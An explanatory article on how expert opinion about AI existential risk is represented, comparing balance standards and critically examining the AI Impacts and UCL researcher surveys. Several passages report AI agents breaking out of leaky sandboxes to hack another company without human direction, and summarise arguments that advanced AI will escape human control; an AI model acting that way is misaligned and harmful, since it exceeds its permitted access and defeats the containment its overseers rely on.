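# Opposing views in expert discussions of AI risk: who is heard, and how balance is measured

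## What balance means in the debate over AI risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Some researchers put that chance above one half, some put it so close to zero that they see nothing to plan for, and some think the question is badly posed. Researchers informally call a person's own estimate "P(doom)". Here, "concerned" experts are those who give catastrophe substantial weight and "skeptical" experts are those who give it little, although each label covers people who agree on little else.

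Most people learn about expert disagreement over AI risk second-hand, through a panel, a legislative hearing, a survey or a news story. The choice of speakers or questions affects perceived consensus, which is how much an audience thinks experts agree, as distinct from how much they actually do. Organisers usually say they want balance, but what balance requires depends on which views exist, how many experts hold each one, and what the audience wants to find out.

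### The main positions

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks AI is likely to escape human control. According to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, he thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. MIRI's staff explain the reasoning in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). They argue that AI progress does not stop at human ability; that systems far beyond it will very probably pursue goals, and very probably the wrong ones; and that a superhuman system with the wrong goals would be lethal. They expect extinction if researchers build such systems with anything like today's understanding, but they think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it.

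Other concerned experts think catastrophe is less likely than not, but still much too likely. CBS News (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the risk at more than 10%. The report came after a colleague had resigned over similar fears. People call such a risk "small" only in comparison with Soares's estimate. The case for acting on even a slim chance comes from multiplying the probability by the number of lives at stake. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), who does not know how worried to be, calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million.

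Yann LeCun thinks ordinary engineering can manage the risk. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, without human direction. LeCun said that the agents had done what people asked of them, that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents are "totally preventable" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

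A fourth group objects to how much attention extinction receives. The researcher Sebastian Benthall uses a textbook formula that defines risk as the product of a hazard, the exposure (the value of what the hazard could destroy) and the vulnerability of that exposure. Benthall (2026) grants that for *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, the exposure is enormous if it includes every future human life. But he objects that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard, and that far more mundane losses are far more likely. Gowers's calculation requires a probability, and Benthall objects that nobody has specified what it is the probability of. Others argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and that misinformation and lost jobs deserve the attention instead.

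Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to transform society, but slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well find drug candidates faster, but clinical trials take years, so the useful question is how to speed up testing without making it less safe. Narayanan and Kapoor had called this outlook "normal technology" in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not imply a small impact.

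### Why "for and against" does not fit

A two-sided debate has to divide these people into two sides, and who ends up on which side depends on the motion. Kapoor and colleagues chart people by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. Many heads of AI companies expect great transformation and few bottlenecks. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing capabilities because they too expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. A debate between a chief executive and one of these critics would appear to represent opposite views, but it would leave out everyone who doubts the premise they share.

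The skeptical side is no more uniform. LeCun runs a new AI company and expects large advances from it. The linguist Emily Bender argues (Bender 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*) that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that lumping protein-folding programs together with chatbots is part of a marketing pitch. In *AI as Social Technology*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the talk of superintelligence to 1990s science fiction and call it a scandal that this still shapes debate. An organiser who books one of them as "the skeptic" is therefore choosing which kind of skepticism the audience will hear.

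Different forecasts do not always lead to a quarrel, either. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel invited two AI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, to debate each other. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) recounts that Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would yield AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought a serious plan was needed at either probability, and they agreed on much more than Patel had expected.

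Some evidence does support the two-sided picture. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong used a group of language models to extract the arguments that guests made on another podcast, Lex Fridman's. On existential risk, they found 106 pessimistic conclusions, 87 optimistic ones and 16 neutral. They paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, and 82% of the 9,182 pairs were contradictory, meaning that one person could not hold both. The figure was 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), likewise sorted its respondents into two worldviews, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Two sides may therefore be a fair simplification of the debate over whether AI threatens human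 survival, but the same division works poorly for debates over what governments should do, how fast change will come, or which harms deserve attention first.

### Equal, proportional, or by weight of evidence

Equal balance gives each side the same number of speakers or the same time, however many experts hold each view. For example, in September 2026 the news site Zeteo announced a pair of essays "from each side of this contentious issue". Soares (2026) wrote one, *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, and Paris Marx, a technology critic who is skeptical of the extinction warnings, wrote the other. This format is sensible for testing arguments, because a reader who wants to know whether Soares's case survives criticism needs a good critic, regardless of how many people agree with the critic. Equal time is also a tolerable fallback when nobody knows how opinion divides. It misleads when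 the audience assumes that equal numbers of experts hold each view. If expert opinion or the evidence strongly favours one view, presenting the two as equally supported is false balance, a fault that researchers have studied mostly in news coverage of climate change.

Proportional balance gives each view a share of speakers or space that matches its share among the relevant experts. It suits an audience that wants to know what experts think, such as a legislator with no time to read the literature. It requires a reliable figure for each view's share and enough seats to represent those shares, and a single panel rarely has that many seats.

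Suppose that one expert in five holds some view, and that an organiser draws four panellists at random from a large pool. Each panellist has a 0.8 chance of not holding the view. The chance that none of the four holds it is therefore

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

If four panellists are drawn at random from a field where one expert in five holds a view, 41% of panels will include nobody who holds it. Another 41% will include exactly one holder, and the remaining 18% will include two or more, giving the view at least half the seats. No panel of four can match the view's true share of 20%, because each seat is 25% of the panel. The organiser would need 14 panellists to have a 95% chance of including at least one holder. A two-sided debate with the view on one side always gives it half the representation, two and a half times its share.

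Random selection is fair on average but quite unreliable for any single panel. Organisers seldom choose speakers at random, and they can reserve a seat for a minority view. But if experts hold five positions and a panel has four seats, at least one position will be left out. Proportional balance works better across a series of hearings or a year of news coverage than within one event. Ten panels of four have forty seats, and a view held by one expert in five would fill about eight of them.

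Balance by weight of evidence gives each view as much prominence as the evidence for it warrants, regardless of how many experts hold it. This is the best of the three standards when a large body of observations supports one view. For example, a programme on whether smoking causes cancer does not need a speaker for each side or a poll of doctors. The standard can also give prominence to a lone dissenter who has better data, which proportional balance cannot do.

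This standard is hard to apply to existential risk from AI because the event has not happened, so there are no past cases from which to compute a rate. Other evidence exists, including laboratory tests, security incidents and arguments from theory, but the two camps disagree about what it implies. Koçak and colleagues found that opposing speakers rarely disagreed about current facts. In their comparison of LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable and describe the present state of the technology in much the same way. LeCun expects gradual development, in which each new danger prompts a countermeasure, much as spam prompted spam filters. Yampolskiy likens permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and holds that a fatal mistake, unlike an ordinary security breach, leaves no second chance. More facts about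 today's systems would not by themselves settle whether failures will remain recoverable.

The Hugging Face incident had a similar reception. LeCun saw it as a case of careless containment, while Gowers, a newcomer reading up on the subject, found aspects of it disturbing. Before weighing the incident as evidence, an editor would have to decide whether a failure that could have been prevented, but wasn't, supports LeCun's view or undermines it. Some smaller questions can be answered by observation, such as whether a given safeguard holds under attack, and an editor can fairly weigh the evidence on each of them. Combining those answers into a judgment about overall risk still requires a forecast.

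There is also no agreed list of experts who could weigh the views on everyone's behalf. Even the field's most distinguished researchers disagree. Bengio, who shared LeCun's prize, said that humanity is "losing control" of AI in an interview published by The Korea Times as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Another possible test is knowledge of the safety literature. The survey that found two worldviews also found that people in the "tool" group knew less about research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Concerned experts can say that skeptics have not done the reading, and skeptics can answer that few people study a danger they consider imaginary. Both may be right, and either way a panel that requires this knowledge is likely to lean towards concern.

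Some institutions look outside the field for advisers. Gowers sits on the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical AI safety, and writes that he accepted "not because I am an expert" but because he was unsure and the stakes were high. Anyone who counts members of scientific panels as experts will therefore include someone who says he is not one.

### What a survey can measure

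Proportional balance requires an estimate of the share of experts who hold each view, which usually comes from surveys. Every survey draws its respondents from a list of people called a sampling frame, such as authors at machine-learning conferences, staff of AI safety organisations, or fellows of national academies. Even a perfectly run survey's results apply only to the people in its frame. If the frame consists of people who chose to work on AI risk, the average level of worry will almost certainly be high, because worry is a common reason for choosing that work.

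A survey's response rate is the fraction of invited people who answer. A low rate does no harm if the people who answer resemble those who do not. If their opinions differ, the survey has non-response bias, and the error can be large. Suppose 200 of 1,000 experts are concerned about AI risk. If 30% of the concerned experts and 10% of the others reply, the survey receives 60 concerned answers and 80 others, so 43% of respondents are concerned, compared with 20% of all the experts. If the two response rates are swapped, the figure falls to 8%. Nobody could tell from the answers alone which had happened. Comparing respondents with the full list by age, country or field helps, but researchers seldom know the opinions of people who never replied. One worry in this field is that people who think AI is not very important have the least reason to answer questions about it or attend a debate.

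A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording or answer format alone. Someone asked to type a percentage may enter 1 for "very unlikely", but might have ticked "one in 10,000" if the form had offered it. Changing the event or the time limit, by contrast, changes the question itself, though headlines often treat the answers as comparable. Bensinger and colleagues quote two statements by Hinton, either of which a newspaper could print as his P(doom): a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and a risk above 50% "of the existential threat", with no date attached.

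Reports of expert opinion often give a median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. A few extreme replies barely move it, but it does not show how widely the answers vary. If nine experts all answer 5%, their median is 5%. The median is also 5% if four answer 0.1%, one answers 5% and four answer 60%, but this second group is split into two opposing camps with one person in between, and its mean is about 27%. A headline that "experts put the risk at 5%" would report the median correctly for both groups but describe only the first group's views. The spread is more useful than the median to anyone assembling a panel, because it shows how many camps there are to invite.

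### What an open letter can measure

Open letters are the other common evidence of what experts think. The best known is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released in May 2023. Its signers called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by its release, Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, listed Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with executives from Microsoft and Google, "but notably not Meta", where LeCun was then chief AI scientist. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement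 Press Release*.

On the web page for its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety gave a modest aim, which was to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A list of names is good evidence of that. After the statement was published in May 2023, nobody could truthfully say that no leading researcher worried about extinction.

The list counts only the people who signed, so it has no denominator from which to calculate a percentage. Some non-signers disagreed. Others may have agreed but disliked the wording, worked for an employer who would have objected, or never received the invitation. A count of signatures can therefore miss supporters, as a letter from September 2026 shows. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026), the mathematician Ben Green announced that 42 mathematicians, all Fellows of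 Britain's national academy of sciences, had written to its president about the speed of AI development. Their text, *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, stresses that none of them has significant involvement with AI companies. Terence Tao, also a Fellow, published Green's post on his own blog with a note that he supported the letter but could not sign it because he had collaborated with the industry.

People who don't sign a letter rarely explain why. Gowers (2026) did in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, but that letter was about AI in mathematics, not extinction. Without such an explanation, a missing name is almost no evidence of a person's opinion.

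A signature is also a coarse measure of what the signer believes. Someone who puts extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both honestly sign the 2023 sentence, since it contains no probability, date or policy. Bensinger and colleagues cite it as "widely endorsed by senior researchers in the field", and in the next sentence state their own view that extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with present methods. Those researchers did endorse the 2023 sentence, but signing it did not commit them to this second claim. Hubinger's 10% would be reason enough to sign, and so would a much smaller probability for anyone who accepts Gowers's multiplication.

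## The AI Impacts surveys of published AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues and calculates the share who reply, a response rate that open letters lack. Katja Grace led the surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Their best-known result is that the median respondent gives a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad.

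That result dates from October 2023. In July 2025 Grace wrote that the 2024 results "should be out soon", in reply to AlexChalk's (2025) question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. She promised them again on 31 October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods. A search in December 2026 found no results from the 2024 round.

The newest available answers are therefore more than three years old and predate much of AI's progress. Respondents gave them seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4 and nearly three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The answers are good evidence of what AI researchers thought in the autumn of 2023, but citing them as current opinion assumes that researchers' views haven't changed since.

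### How the 2023 survey worked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 survey results in a preprint. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a revised version under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. The journal version adds a breakdown by seniority and a comparison with other surveys, but only the preprint gives the exact means for the extinction questions.

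The team collected about 21,800 names from work published in 2022 at six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Messages to 1,607 addresses failed, which left 18,459 people who could have answered. This sampling frame gives a doctoral student with one accepted paper the same weight as a Turing Award winner, and it excludes an economist or philosopher who has studied AI risk for a decade but has no paper at one of the six venues.

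The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It did include some of the team's names and affiliations and links to earlier rounds, so recipients who looked these up could have guessed more about the survey. As a test, the team first offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. It also sent an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders. Payment gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to answer.

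When the survey closed on 24 October, 2,778 people had answered at least one question, or 15% of those with working addresses. That rate is low, but ordinary for a survey of this kind. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. She says the larger University College London survey had a response rate of 4%.

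Most respondents saw only some of the questions, which kept the median time to 16 minutes. Software randomly chose each person's questions and their wording. This makes the groups comparable, so if two groups give clearly different answers to two versions of a question, the wording is the cause.

The technique exposed some large framing effects. The team asked when AI would reach "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents to this question received probabilities and estimated the years, while the rest received years and estimated the probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance of the milestone 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The respondents as a whole put a 50% chance at 2047. A different group, asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and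 more cheaply, put it at 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why two such similar questions produced answers 69 years apart.

### What the survey asked about catastrophe

Two questions dealt with catastrophe, and at least 95% of respondents answered some version of each. The first asked people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity. These ranged from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

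The second question, at the end of the survey, had three versions. About half the respondents saw a version asking how likely it was that "future AI advances" would either drive humanity extinct or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. A quarter saw a version that replaced "future AI advances" with a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The remaining quarter saw the first version with a time limit, "within the next 100 years".

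The words about disempowerment cover futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. A respondent who gives literal extinction a 1% chance and permanent loss of control a further 4% should answer 5%. A newspaper that reports this as a "5% chance of extinction" has multiplied that person's extinction estimate by five. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace says her team wanted to capture every outcome that would in effect be the end of humanity, but she acknowledges as a weakness that nobody knows how much of the 5% is extinction itself. She adds that AI researchers often seem more concerned about other things. The broad wording does fit the usual definition of existential risk.

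The first version also doesn't specify how AI would cause the outcome. A war fought with AI weapons would count, and so would a virus that someone engineered with AI's help. Two people could therefore both answer 5% but disagree about which dangers a safety policy would need to address.

### What the respondents answered

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
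| Long-run impact is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Responses vary more than the medians suggest. On the first question, 42% of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of less than 5%, 20% gave it at least 5% but less than 10%, about 28% gave it between 10% and 25%, and about one in ten gave it 25% or more. Soares, who thinks catastrophe more likely than not, would be at the far end of that last group. LeCun would be among the 42%, along with many people who are less sure than he is. A debate between the two would represent the edges of the distribution, with most of the field somewhere between them.

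Neither version of the paper gives the share who answered exactly zero. On the first question, 64% of respondents put more than zero on both the best and the worst outcome, so at most 36% can have put zero on the worst. Responses to the 100-year question suggest that a sizeable group answered zero or very close to it. The middle half of the responses spans 19.9 percentage points, most naturally read as 0.1% to 20%, which would mean a quarter of those who were asked that question answered 0.1% or less. The anonymised answers are online, so anyone can count the zeros. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a December 2024 post, introduces open-source code for such analysis, written by Tom Adamczewski for a study of the forecast dates.

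The higher answers pull up the means. On the question with the mean of 16.2%, 53% of respondents answered below 10%, so their answers contributed no more than 5.3 points to the mean. The other 47% must have averaged at least 23%. A reporter can accurately quote the mean to alarm readers or the median to reassure them.

Grace and colleagues nevertheless found that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of those optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to the extremely bad outcome. This group made up about a third of all respondents, and more than half of everyone who gave that outcome 5% or more. A panel that pairs an optimist with someone worried about extinction presents the two views as opposed, though researchers often hold both. Many pessimists also had mixed views, with 59% giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

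Other answers fit neither camp's account of the field. 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstanding AI research. Yet 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and 54% said that the problem of AI systems doing exactly what one asks for, instead of what one wants, was very important or among the most important in the field. The spread of false information ranked first among eleven listed harms that might occur over the next thirty years, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

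Respondents were almost evenly divided on the pace of AI. When the team asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. These may be the most dated of the 2023 results. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Different wording or a different sample could account for much of the difference, so the two figures do not measure a trend. Still, the newer result is reason enough not to use the 2023 split as a guide to opinion in late 2026.

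The median probability given to the extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the median for the extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both later rounds. The share wanting more priority for safety research rose from 49% to 68% and then 70%. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which came before and after the launch of ChatGPT, the date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047, but their estimates of the danger did not rise. The mean for the extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Means on the direct extinction questions hardly changed, going from 15.7% to 16.2% on the general version and from 20.5% to 19.4% on the version about control.

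The 2022 round was smaller, with 738 respondents, all of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML. The change in sample probably does not explain the results, because the 2023 respondents who had published at those two conferences answered much like the rest. Researchers who began to expect powerful AI sooner did not, on average, think it more dangerous than before.

### Objections to the survey, and Grace's replies

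Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association that runs the AAAI conference, declined to take part because he thought the questions were framed from a doom perspective. In an FAQ, Grace answers a similar criticism without mentioning him. Half the respondents got questions about everyday risks such as misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rule before extinction was mentioned, even as an example. The direct question about extinction came at the end. Much of the survey is not about danger but about when AI will be able to do things like fold laundry, win at poker or write a bestselling novel.

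Dietterich's complaint is unfair as a description of the whole survey, but it has more force against the three extinction questions, each of which asks about catastrophe without also offering a good outcome. The mean for the worst outcome was 9% on the balanced five-way question, while the means on the three one-sided questions ran from 14.4% to 19.4%. Some of the gap may have other causes, since only the one-sided questions mention disempowerment and only the five-way question makes the answers add up to 100%. But the gap is in the direction one would expect if the framing raised the answers, and the order of the questions does not account for it. The medians differ much less, so this objection counts against the mean of 16.2% more than the median of 5%.

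Refusals like Dietterich's could also cause non-response bias. Grace knows of a few. In the 2024 round, she gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't responded. Twelve used it, and two of them cited effects they expected such research to have, such as advocacy for slowing AI. She thinks motives like these might account for at most about 10% of non-respondents, and that even then they would have little effect on the results.

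The arithmetic mostly supports her. Suppose that 10% of the 2023 non-respondents declined on principle, that all of them would have given the extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%, and that everyone else resembles the respondents. The share of the whole sampling frame giving at least 5% would then be 53%, compared with 58% among respondents. If the true proportion were two in twelve, the share would be just under half and the median would fall below 5%. Twelve replies are too few to distinguish between these two proportions.

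The more common worry is that people who are very concerned about AI are especially keen to answer. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers probably take part at a higher rate, and a handful wrote to check that their colleagues had received invitations. But she argues that there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said that they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the answer one would expect from a safety researcher. If all of them gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, then 53% of the other respondents did too.

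Her best evidence comes from respondents at the other end of that scale, who had given the subject "a little" or "very little" thought. Their median answer on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as the full sample's. People who have barely considered a topic are unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey to promote a view of it. Respondents who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of 9%. Thinking about it may have made them more worried, or they may have thought about it more because they were already worried. Grace and colleagues do not claim to know which.

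This check deals well with enthusiasts but less well with dismissive experts, who may have thought hard about the subject, concluded that it is nonsense and ignored the invitation. Comparing the people who answered cannot show how many such experts there are. If researchers who give catastrophe at least 5% were only 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share of the sampling frame would be 50%, not 58%. At twice as likely it would be 41%, and at three times as likely 32%. The claim that *most* published AI researchers gave catastrophe at least 5% in 2023 therefore depends on the two groups having replied at fairly similar rates. It is much safer to claim that a large minority did, because that would be true even if the bias were several times stronger than anything the checks suggest.

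The team also looked up public details for samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women answered at 66% of the base rate, people in industry at 61%, researchers with at least 1,000 citations at 69%, and people in Asia at 84%. These gaps affect the results only where the under-represented group has different views. Women gave less extreme forecasts in both directions, but they made up only about one in ten of the people invited. Industry and academic researchers had the same median on the extinction questions, 5%. Among highly cited authors, 59% gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more, about the same share as among everyone else. That share fell to 48% among people with at least 20 years in their field. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia had a median of 10% on the extinction questions, twice that of Europeans and North Americans, so more answers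 from them would have made researchers look more worried.

Some critics suspect that the survey serves its funders' interests. The 2023 round received money from Open Philanthropy, and the journal version also credits the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Grace replies that such funding has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. Readers don't have to rely on her word, because the team preregistered its analysis plan and published all the questions.

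Another objection concerns the numbers rather than the sample, since people unused to probabilities may write 5% when they mean something far smaller. In an experiment by a different group of researchers, members of the public gave far lower estimates of the risk when asked for them as "1 in X". Grace answers in the AI Impacts FAQ that a person who means one in a million, but feels obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1. She adds that many respondents gave much more than 5%, and that it would be odd if they all meant tiny numbers too. The quartiles of the 100-year question support her, since they would be unlikely to span 19.9 points unless some people had typed fractions of a percent.

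The 5% is probably not a typing habit, but the survey contains a clear sign that it isn't a considered estimate of one in twenty either. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the question about that specific risk should get a lower answer than the broader question. It got a higher one, with a mean of 19.4% against 16.2% and a median of 10% against 5%. Chance would produce a gap in means that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys, and the 2022 results show the same pattern. Presumably, naming a specific way for things to go wrong made the danger easier to imagine. Respondents reporting a probability they had worked out would not answer this way, so their answers are better read as "a real possibility, though not the likeliest outcome".

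Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, goes further and calls any such number "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that without past cases, averaging many hunches only produces another hunch, and she quotes the survey paper on how badly subject experts tend to forecast. Grace agrees that the figures are rough and unlikely to be reliable, but gives two reasons for collecting them. First, the survey disproved the claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. Second, governments already rely on somebody's guess when they decide whether to speed up or restrain a technology.

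Shendruk is right that nobody should use 5% as if it were an accident rate, including in calculations like Gowers's. But her argument does not make the survey a worse measure of opinion, because an organiser who wants to know how many researchers take the danger seriously needs their hunches, whether or not those hunches are accurate.

Other surveys agree only loosely with these results. The closest match that Grace and colleagues list is a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which asked NeurIPS and ICML authors about the same five outcomes and had a 20% response rate. The median for "extremely bad" was 2%. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked computational linguists whether decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. In 2023, the Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with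 AI in the end", and 72% were optimistic and 17% pessimistic. All three results are consistent with a substantial worried minority, but the 2019 median shows that the AI Impacts figure of 5% can fall by more than half with a different sample and year.

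## The University College London survey: what worries AI researchers most

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% of those who replied mentioned existential risk. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) present this figure as a corrective to public debate, which in their view is dominated by a few powerful voices. Eight months before the UCL survey opened, respondents to the AI Impacts survey had estimated probabilities instead, and their median for extinction or something comparably bad was 5%. Someone deciding how many seats concerned experts deserve on a panel could cite either result, though the two seem to support opposite conclusions.

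### Who received the survey and who answered

No list of AI researchers existed, so the team built one from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before peer review. It gathered 43,325 papers submitted between January 2020 and February 2024 under four headings: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. These papers had 165,226 authors. The list is broader than the one AI Impacts drew from six venues, and includes scientists from other fields who applied AI tools in their own work and social scientists who study AI.

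The team emailed 99,516 of the authors, chosen at random, sent two reminders and paid nobody. By the time the survey closed on 22 July, 7,595 people (7.6% of those invited) had started it and 5,318 (5.3%) had finished. The team analysed 4,260 of the finished surveys, or 4.3% of the number invited. O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, which counts everyone who started, while Katja Grace, in the AI Impacts FAQ, puts it at 4%, which matches the share analysed.

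Response rates can be compared fairly only if both surveys count responses the same way. The AI Impacts rate of 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question, and 14% of its invitees reached the last one. The closest UCL equivalents are 7.6% and 5.3%, about half the AI Impacts rate on the first count and less than half on the second. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe their rate as in line with the 8% that Luye Bao obtained with a similar method in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). But Bao counted only people who completed at least 80% of the questions, and excluded email addresses that bounced. The comparable UCL figure is 5.3%, or about 6.5% if its emails bounced as often as Bao's did.

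Grace also wrote that the UCL team hadn't been transparent about how it chose its population, had apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys, and didn't appear to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. Her FAQ dates from October 2025, when the team's main publication was the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The 2026 paper addresses the first two points. It describes the arXiv list and says that the team kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form, but it doesn't explain why roughly a thousand people would finish a survey without doing so. The team accepts that people who answer such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative, but did not compare them with those who didn't respond.

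That is a real weakness, but it probably doesn't undermine the finding that few researchers name existential risk. If people whose main worry is extinction were only a third as likely to reply as everyone else, they would still make up a little under 10% of the invited authors.

The age of the answers matters more. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) noted that the survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. By December 2026 the answers were nearly two and a half years old. The AI Impacts results are about as old, so time alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 3% and 5%, but neither survey measures current opinion.

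### Turning 3,718 answers into percentages

Of the 4,260 people in the analysis, 3,718 wrote something in the box for their main worry. The team first tried software that groups texts by topic but found it unhelpful, so people sorted the answers. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and assigned each answer to up to three.

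Ananya Karanam, the main coder, describes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* spending the summer reading thousands of replies, and acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. The paper gives no figure for how often a second reader would have made the same choices. The table below shows the eight most common worries, followed by five with some connection to losing control of advanced AI.

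| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General societal impacts | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified fears) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

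Existential risk came sixteenth, with about 126 answers. More people complained about hype, including one who thought others treated AI as evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". But no worry came close to one answer in eight. Every share was small because the team divided the answers among some fifty categories, so it would be as accurate to write "only 9%" in a headline about misinformation as "only 3%" in one about extinction.

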